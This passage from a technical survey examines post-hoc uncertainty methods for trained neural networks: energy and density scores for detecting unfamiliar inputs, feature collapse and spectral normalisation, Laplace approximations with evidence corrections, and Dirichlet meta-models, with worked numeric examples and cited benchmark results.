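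Their explanation is that training raises the log-sum-exp on familiar inputs. A gradient step raises the logit of the labelled class y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its class's probability. If the logits could move freely, a small step would change the log-sum-exp in proportion to

p_y − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

A small gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, taken directly on the logits, changes their log-sum-exp in proportion to the labelled class's probability minus the sum of all the squared class probabilities. With logits (2, 0), this difference is 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09 if class 1 is the label and 0.12 − 0.79 = −0.67 if class 2 is. It is never negative when the labelled class is already the most likely one. Late in training that holds for most training cases, so their log-sum-exp tends to rise. This argument doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs, whose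 log-sum-exp stays lower only if the network happens to respond to them more weakly.

The overall level of the logits also varies less in practice than it could in theory. The changes in the logits at each step add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never alters the average of the final layer's weight vectors. If that average starts out small, or a penalty on large weights shrinks it, the average logit is nearly the same for every input. When the average logit is exactly zero,

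log-sum-exp = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K.

The score then depends only on the class probabilities. Logits of (1, −1), for example, again give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and their log-sum-exp is 1.13. In such a network, the energy adds no information about the input beyond the class probabilities, though it gives much more weight to the very small ones.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of their log-sum-exp score with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number. The highest softmax probabilities are nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the log-sum-exp values are 11.19 and 7.11. But a detector with a threshold uses only the order of the scores, and both methods rank the CIFAR-10 image higher. In their own tests, the average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell for house numbers and for photographs of textures.

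*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) later compared the energy with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, averaging over 25 runs of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The two scores' AUROCs were within about half a point of each other on all three collections of unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 ImageNet models, and the scores based on logits, including the energy, accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

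Li and colleagues attribute many of these errors to confusing uncertainty about which class an image belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any known class. An ordinary ImageNet photograph may show several objects, each with a valid label, so the logits rightly indicate uncertainty about the class. An unfamiliar image may strongly resemble one known class and produce logits that indicate no uncertainty. In their tests, logit scores distinguished ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

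Training on examples of unfamiliar images can determine the level of the logits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network with a penalty for energy that was too high on familiar images or too low on images from a large web collection. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. This fine-tuning changes the base model, and methods of this kind can worsen performance in other ways. When Li and colleagues used a related method that trains the network to give all classes equal probability on outlier images, accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

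### Different inputs, identical features

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the class depends only on the first, and the second is always near 0 in the training data. A network that keeps only the first number can classify every training case correctly. But it also gives (0, 0) and (0, 100) the same features, which is called feature collapse. Any score computed from those features, such as a Mahalanobis distance or an energy, is then the same for both inputs, even though only (0, 100) is far from the training data.

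A classifier can learn to tell cats from vehicles without learning any feature that tells cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

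To estimate how much this matters for larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on web images, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% on a hard collection. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong. A linear classifier can't separate a cluster from a ring around it, but a method that measures distance from the cluster's center can. The experiment shows that these features don't make the separation easy, but they may still contain the information needed for it.

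A detector may also fail to use information that is in the features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions of feature space that best revealed one collection of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, and a user who has only familiar data can't tell which directions to keep.

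### Making the network preserve distances

One way to rule out feature collapse is to require that distances between features reflect distances between inputs. For features z(x) and some distance d between inputs, the two-sided Lipschitz condition is

L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ U · d(x, x′), with L > 0.

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. The network that keeps only the first number violates the lower bound, because it gives (0, 0) and (0, 100) the same features even though the inputs are 100 apart.

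No ordinary image classifier can satisfy the condition for every possible input. A continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions always maps some distinct inputs to the same output, and a ResNet-50 reduces about 150,000 pixel values to 2,048 features. At best, the condition can hold among the images a user cares about.

Spectral normalisation is a common way to encourage a network to preserve distances between inputs. During training, it divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limits how much a layer can expand distances, but doesn't stop it from shrinking them. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two numbers and replaces the second with 0 has a spectral norm of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged even though it removes any difference in the second number.

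The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c < 1, then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

The term g can cancel only part of the difference between x and x′. With c = 0.5, a layer can shrink a distance by at most half. Ten such layers could still shrink it by a factor of a thousand or expand it by a factor of 58, so the guarantee for a deep network is weak.

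Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the combined density to flag unfamiliar inputs. It separately uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to measure doubt between classes. The method is only partly post-hoc, because a network trained without spectral normalisation would have to be retrained to get the normalised features.

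The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, so it takes five times as much compute to run as one network.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

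DDU did about as well as the ensemble and had the same accuracy as the ordinary network. But it differs from the ordinary network in both the training and the score, so we can't tell from these figures how much spectral normalisation contributed.

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. A ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation gave the clothing clearly lower feature densities than the digits. The densities overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections. This comparison changed both the architecture and the normalisation, and a later experiment suggests that the architecture mattered more. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) reports an AUROC of 99% on the same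 task for a ResNet-18 both with and without spectral normalisation.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether DDU and similar methods also detect mistakes when the data gradually change. A feature density isn't a probability of being right, so they couldn't compute its ECE. Instead, they measured how well each score separated correct from wrong predictions over clean and altered images together. The first three tests added artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The fourth used a driving simulator in which the sun went down and rain increased. In that test and one of the first three, which also used driving scenes, the networks classified every pixel.

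| Data | Softmax entropy | DDU density | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 78.2% | 67.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 76.2% | 63.5% | 78.8% | 82.4% |
| Street scenes, corrupted | 81.5% | 73.1% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| Simulated driving | 85.4% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 86.3% |

SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, but replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. SNGP computes its score from its predictions, while DDU uses a density. Postels and colleagues say SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy, though the two performed almost equally in the simulator.

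DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and worse than guessing in the simulator. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since DDU measures uncertainty between classes with a different score. Still, the softmax probabilities that the network already provides would have been a better guide than the density for deciding when to trust the simulated car's vision.

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation in networks trained on handwritten digits, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. Stronger regularisation clearly helped only a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its activations. It did not clearly help DDU or SNGP, as it should have if these methods work because they preserve distances. They suspect the distance measure is the problem, because straight-line distance between pixel values poorly reflects differences in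 what images show. For example, moving a whole photograph sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than adding a small animal to it.

### Going back to an earlier layer

For an already trained network, Jimenez and Katzfuss take the features from an earlier layer instead. In a plain stack of layers, each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so a difference between inputs that one layer removes can't reappear later, but an earlier layer may still contain it.

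To choose the layer, they compute the share of the variation among training features that lies within classes:

tr(S_W) / tr(S_T),

where S_W is the covariance around the class means and S_T is the covariance around the overall mean. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed. Among the layers above that limit, they pick the one where assigning each validation input to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then reduce the number of features and fit a Gaussian to each class.

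With VGG-16 on the digits and clothing, this raised the AUROC from 93% to almost 100% without retraining the network. The ResNet-18 was already at 99% and stayed there. The method also fits a new final layer to the earlier features. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Fitting a single temperature might have improved the ECE as much.

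The ratio can't rule out feature collapse, however, because it uses only familiar data. In the example with pairs of numbers, suppose the first number has a mean of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each. The ratio is 0.5, well above the limit, yet (0, 0) and (0, 100) have the same features. The ratio can also be low when unfamiliar inputs have distinct features, if each class forms a tight cluster and those inputs fall elsewhere. The VGG-16 result is encouraging, but clothing is easy to tell from digits, and an early layer keeps more variation irrelevant to whether an input is familiar.

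### When the density itself is correct

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set all estimation problems aside and assume that the true density of the familiar data is known. Their objection is that a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If g is an invertible change of coordinates, the density at the new point g(x) is

p(x) / |det J(x)|,

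where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which g expands a small volume around x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. We could also record each measurement as x² or x⁴, and either would contain the same information as x.

| Point | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
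|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

Between the first column and the last, the point 0.1 changes from the more unusual point to the more ordinary one. Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a reversal is always possible, because for practically any continuous positive score, some change of coordinates turns the density into that score. Requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

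Training only partly determines the feature coordinates in which density is measured. An invertible linear change of features doesn't affect how inputs rank by density, because it scales all volumes by the same factor. But a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can move without affecting any logit. A network could stretch some regions along those directions and squeeze others, which would change the density ranking without changing any prediction.

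One reply is that the theorem describes a worst case, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that practitioners rarely choose features in a way that defeats a detector. They also discuss concurrent work that attributes detection failures to bad density estimates instead. That work assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, so the correct density of every unfamiliar input is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh correctly answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. But an image of a house number would have such a tiny density among noisy CIFAR-10 images that only an extreme change of coordinates could make it look ordinary, so their objection matters most for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

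A ratio of two densities avoids the problem. If q is the density of the unfamiliar inputs, a change of coordinates divides p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, so q(x)/p(x) stays the same. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is also what determines the probability that an input is unfamiliar:

P(unfamiliar | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)),

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues give an example where the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At x = −3, the familiar density is very low, so a density detector would flag the input. But the unfamiliar density is about 3,000 times lower, so the input is almost certainly familiar. Ranking inputs by the correct familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them by the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density gives 92.1%. A badly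 wrong model of the familiar data, such as a Gaussian centred at −10, would do almost as well as the ratio because it ranks nearly all inputs in the same order.

Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit to familiar data steadily worsened. The two can also improve together, as in Müller and Hein's tests, where dividing features by their length brought them closer to Gaussian and usually improved detection. But Li and colleagues' result means that a good fit to familiar data is not evidence of a good detector.

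Li and colleagues conclude that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. They are right that the scores are not the probability that an input is unfamiliar, but a score can still be a useful warning, as DDU's 97.9% on house numbers suggests. Using the ratio instead requires some idea of q, and therefore a guess about which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Li and colleagues tested such a guess by training a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

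## Fitting uncertainty over the weights of a finished network

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights, centred on their trained values, to estimate how much uncertainty the training data leave in its predictions. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of modern networks.

### From a loss to error bars

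Suppose training minimises

E(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(θ, x_i), y_i) + ½ θᵀΛθ,

where θ holds all the weights, f(θ, x) is the network's output, ℓ is the log loss and Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties on large weights. (For regression, ℓ is the squared error divided by twice the noise variance.) The method treats the penalty as a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any data arrive. Here the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Λ⁻¹. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior, which describes the weights given the data, is then proportional to e^(−E(θ)).

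The loss has to be a sum over the training cases. Most software minimises the average instead, and using that average with 50,000 cases would make the standard deviations about 224 times too large.

Near the trained weights θ̃, a second-order expansion gives

E(θ) ≈ E(θ̃) + gᵀ(θ − θ̃) + ½(θ − θ̃)ᵀA(θ − θ̃),

where g is the gradient and A is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. At a minimum g is zero, and the posterior is approximately Gaussian with mean θ̃ and covariance A⁻¹. A steep valley in the loss gives a narrow Gaussian and a flat one gives a wide Gaussian. The true posterior may have many peaks, so *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one solution.

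To get from weights to predictions, the linearised version replaces the network with

f(θ̃, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̃),

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the output for x has mean f(θ̃, x) and covariance

J(x)(H + Λ)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, with H = Σ J(x_i)ᵀW_iJ(x_i).

W_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs for training case i. In a classifier the outputs are logits, and the user averages the softmax over logits drawn from this Gaussian. With two classes, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the averaged probability is 0.78.

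Linearising the network helps, even though it adds another approximation. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that weights drawn from the Gaussian fit the data badly when used in the real network, but not when used in the linearised one. For example, in a network that outputs w₁w₂x, with both weights trained to 1, raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the output, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. A draw of (2.4, −0.4) makes the real network output about −x, but the linearised network still outputs x.

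### Training that stops short of the minimum

For a single weight with E(w) = 2(w − 1)², the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If training stops at w = 0.6, the gradient is −1.6 and the curvature is 4. Ignoring the gradient gives a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation, but centred at 0.6 instead of 1. Its central 90% interval contains only 79% of the true posterior probability.

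The software paper *laplax* (2025) points out that the linearised form gives a valid covariance matrix at any weights, as long as the penalty is strictly convex. This is useful because exact minima are hard to reach, but it means that a user cannot tell from a valid matrix whether the weights are at a minimum. In this example, subtracting the gradient divided by the curvature would correct the centre: 0.6 − (−1.6)/4 = 1. In a real network the curvature varies with the weights, so this step may not reach a minimum.

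The centre is also wrong if the prior differs from the penalty used in training. Suppose training reached w = 1 with no penalty, and someone then adds a prior that contributes ½w² to the loss. The minimum moves to 0.8, but the Gaussian stays centred at 1.

These errors don't change the predictions of the linearised method, which uses the network's outputs as its means. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that the errors cause harm by affecting the choice of Λ. The error bars can depend heavily on Λ because a confident classifier's data add little curvature. With two classes, W_i is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a training case with probability 0.5 but only about 0.001 for one with probability 0.999.

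One way to choose Λ is to maximise the model evidence, the probability of the training labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. Its logarithm is approximately

−½(θ̃ᵀΛθ̃ + log det(Λ⁻¹H + I)) + constant.

If all weights share one penalty λ, the maximum satisfies λ = γ/‖θ̃‖², where γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine well. If early stopping leaves the weight vector twice as long as it should be and γ stays the same, λ is a quarter of what it should be, and the standard deviation doubles in directions that the data don't determine. On a toy regression problem with a 2,600-weight network, Antorán and colleagues got error bars wider than the overall spread of the outcomes.

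The recommended procedure keeps the trained weights θ̃ for computing J and H but fits the linearised model's weights separately. The linearised model's loss is convex, so it has a well-defined minimum θ⋆. The procedure alternates between minimising this loss and maximising the evidence with θ⋆ in place of θ̃, then uses the resulting Λ for the error bars. The network is not retrained, and its predictions remain the predictive means.

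Training the network for longer does not remove the need to correct the evidence. Antorán and colleagues compared the predictive distributions from the original and corrected evidence at different stages of training, and the difference between them grew as training went on.

### Why normalisation removes the minimum

Normalisation layers rescale the activations inside a network. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the weights just before it by k > 0 multiplies the activations, their mean and their standard deviation by k, so k cancels out and the predictions don't change. But the penalty on those weights is multiplied by k², so shrinking k always lowers the loss. Since k = 0 would mean dividing by zero, the loss has no minimum for training to reach.

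The value of k that training produces depends on settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. k affects the error bars because multiplying the weights by k divides their derivatives by k and their curvature by k². For a single such weight with derivative 1, data curvature 4 and λ = 1, the output variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. With k = 10 and the same λ, the derivative is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.04, so the variance is 0.01/(0.04 + 1), or about 0.01. The standard deviation falls from 0.45 to 0.10, although the network's predictions are the same.

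Dividing λ by k² would restore the variance to 0.2. Maximising the evidence does this automatically if the normalised weights have their own λ, but not if they share one with weights whose scale hasn't changed. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate penalty for each normalised group of weights, which usually means one per layer. They prove that the error bars don't depend on k when these separate penalties are used with the corrected evidence.

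*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) gives another solution, which sets each weight's penalty to a constant a times that weight's data curvature. In the example, a = 0.25 gives a penalty of 1 before the rescaling and 0.01 after it, and the variance is 0.2 both times. Only a has to be fitted, and the error bars don't depend on k for any value of a.

### What the corrections achieved

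The table gives the log loss on test data, where lower is better. The "original" evidence is computed with the trained weights, and the "corrected" evidence with the linearised model's weights. The first three networks classify handwritten digits, and the U-Net reconstructs images from incomplete scans. These four networks each have at most 46,000 weights, few enough to compute H exactly. The ResNet-50 networks classify CIFAR-10 images and have 23 million weights each. FixUp is a way of training without normalisation layers.

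| Network | Original, one λ | Original, λ per layer | Corrected, one λ | Corrected, λ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| ResNet | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Pre-ResNet | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50, FixUp | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

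All four versions use the same mean outputs, so only the error bars differ. Correcting the evidence made a far larger difference than giving each layer its own λ. Antorán and colleagues say that the correction helped in every setting, but the transformer gained nothing from it once each layer had its own λ. Separate λs helped the U-Net a lot but didn't help the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that the error bars don't depend on k but doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

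A simplified linear model did better still on ResNet-50, reaching 0.109 with batch normalisation and 0.096 with FixUp. It leaves out terms that cancel when every layer except the last is normalised. These terms don't cancel with FixUp, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement there. The comparison includes neither the plain network nor a fitted temperature, so it shows how to repair the Laplace approximation but not whether the repaired version is worth the extra work.

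### Larger and fine-tuned models

For 23 million weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries. A common approximation called KFAC treats each layer separately and represents its block of H by two much smaller matrices. Antorán and colleagues used KFAC for ResNet-50. Antorán Cabiscol later avoided it by sampling from the posterior with stochastic gradient descent, and applied this method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

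For language models, people often restrict the Gaussian to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a Gaussian to those matrices after fine-tuning. It replaces the exact curvature with the Fisher information, which is built from products of gradients. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) explains that the Fisher information is never negative, whereas the exact curvature of a large model can be negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance.

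Fine-tuning doesn't remove the mismatch between prior and penalty. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA as starting from weights fitted by maximum likelihood, adding a Gaussian prior, and keeping the Gaussian approximation centred on those weights, as in the case where the minimum moved to 0.8 but the centre stayed at 1. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace Inference* (2025) notes that even the method's KFAC matrices take a lot of memory, and that each test input needs a backward pass through the model.

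The gains can be small. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on common-sense questions and applied the Laplace approximation to the final classification layer, treating its weights as independent. Calibration improved, but the paper calls the effect modest. When the model could skip the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher with the approximation than without it.

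*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) skips fine-tuning and computes the curvature at a fixed checkpoint of a language model. The assumption that the weights are at a minimum of the loss is then more doubtful than it would be after fine-tuning, because the checkpoint is where someone else's training stopped.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a symmetry that exists even without normalisation layers. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the predictions stay the same if its incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10. With one weight of 1 on each side, this raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to about 100, which distorts the evidence and the choice of λ. Unlike with normalisation, a minimum exists because the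 penalty is lowest when the two sides are balanced, but early stopping may leave them unbalanced.

### A Dirichlet model on frozen features

Training a small second network to predict the uncertainty avoids assumptions about the minimum. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, feed features from several layers of a frozen classifier into such a network. For each input, the second network outputs positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution over vectors of class probabilities. The mean probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's, and a larger α₀ means a narrower distribution. For example, (7, 2, 1) and (70, 20, 10) both give mean probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the standard deviation of the first class's probability drops from 0.14 to 0.05 with the larger α's.

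The training loss for each case is the average log loss of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform Dirichlet. The second network can train on the same data as the classifier.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object that a model can't learn from labels how wide this distribution over class probabilities should be. Each label is drawn from the true class probabilities for its input, so it provides evidence about them. But those probabilities are fixed for each input, so the data contain no draws from a distribution over them.

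Without the penalty, the best distribution always has zero width. The log loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean probability is never higher than the average loss over the distribution. For example, after 10 coin tosses with 5 heads, the average loss is lowest when the distribution puts all its mass on a heads probability of 0.5.

With the penalty, λ determines the width. If the second network could choose the α's freely for each input, a general solution that Bengs and colleagues quote implies that the best choice is

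α_k = 1 + p_k/λ,

where p_k is the observed share of class k. The sum α₀ is then K + 1/λ for every input. With λ = 0.1, a coin that lands heads half the time gets (6, 6) after 10 tosses and still gets (6, 6) after 10 million. The cause is that the penalty applies to every case, so it grows as fast as the data.

Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations, which show the effect of λ more clearly than they show the failure to learn from more data. They measured the distribution's width by its entropy, which could be at most about 10 bits. After 10 tosses of a fair coin, the best distribution had an entropy of 0 for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 for λ = 0.1 and 9.6 for λ = 1. After 100,000 tosses, the last two had fallen to 1.6 and 3.2. Under the formula above, they could not fall like this. The entropies seem to depend only on the number of tosses divided by λ, as they would if the penalty were counted once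 for the whole dataset.

The Laplace approximation counts the prior once, as ordinary Bayesian inference does. Each new case adds to H while Λ stays the same, so a hundred times as many similar cases reduce the standard deviation to about a tenth of its value in directions that the data determine. In the other directions, the standard deviation still depends on the prior.

The Dirichlet's width can still be a useful warning, because detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires it to be larger for them than for familiar ones. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 86.4% with softmax entropy to 100.0%, and for detecting Tiny ImageNet images from 87.5% to 98.1%. Much of the gain on house numbers came from using several layers, since the Dirichlet model reached only about 91% with the final layer's features alone. The Dirichlet model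 was less useful for finding mistakes on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, its best AUROC for this was 85.8%, compared with 87.2% for the original softmax entropy.

In these tests, information about uncertainty came from noisy images as well as from the labels. Shen and colleagues added noise to validation images, treated the noisy copies as unfamiliar, and stopped training when the model best separated them from the clean ones. This requires no extra data, but it relies on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.
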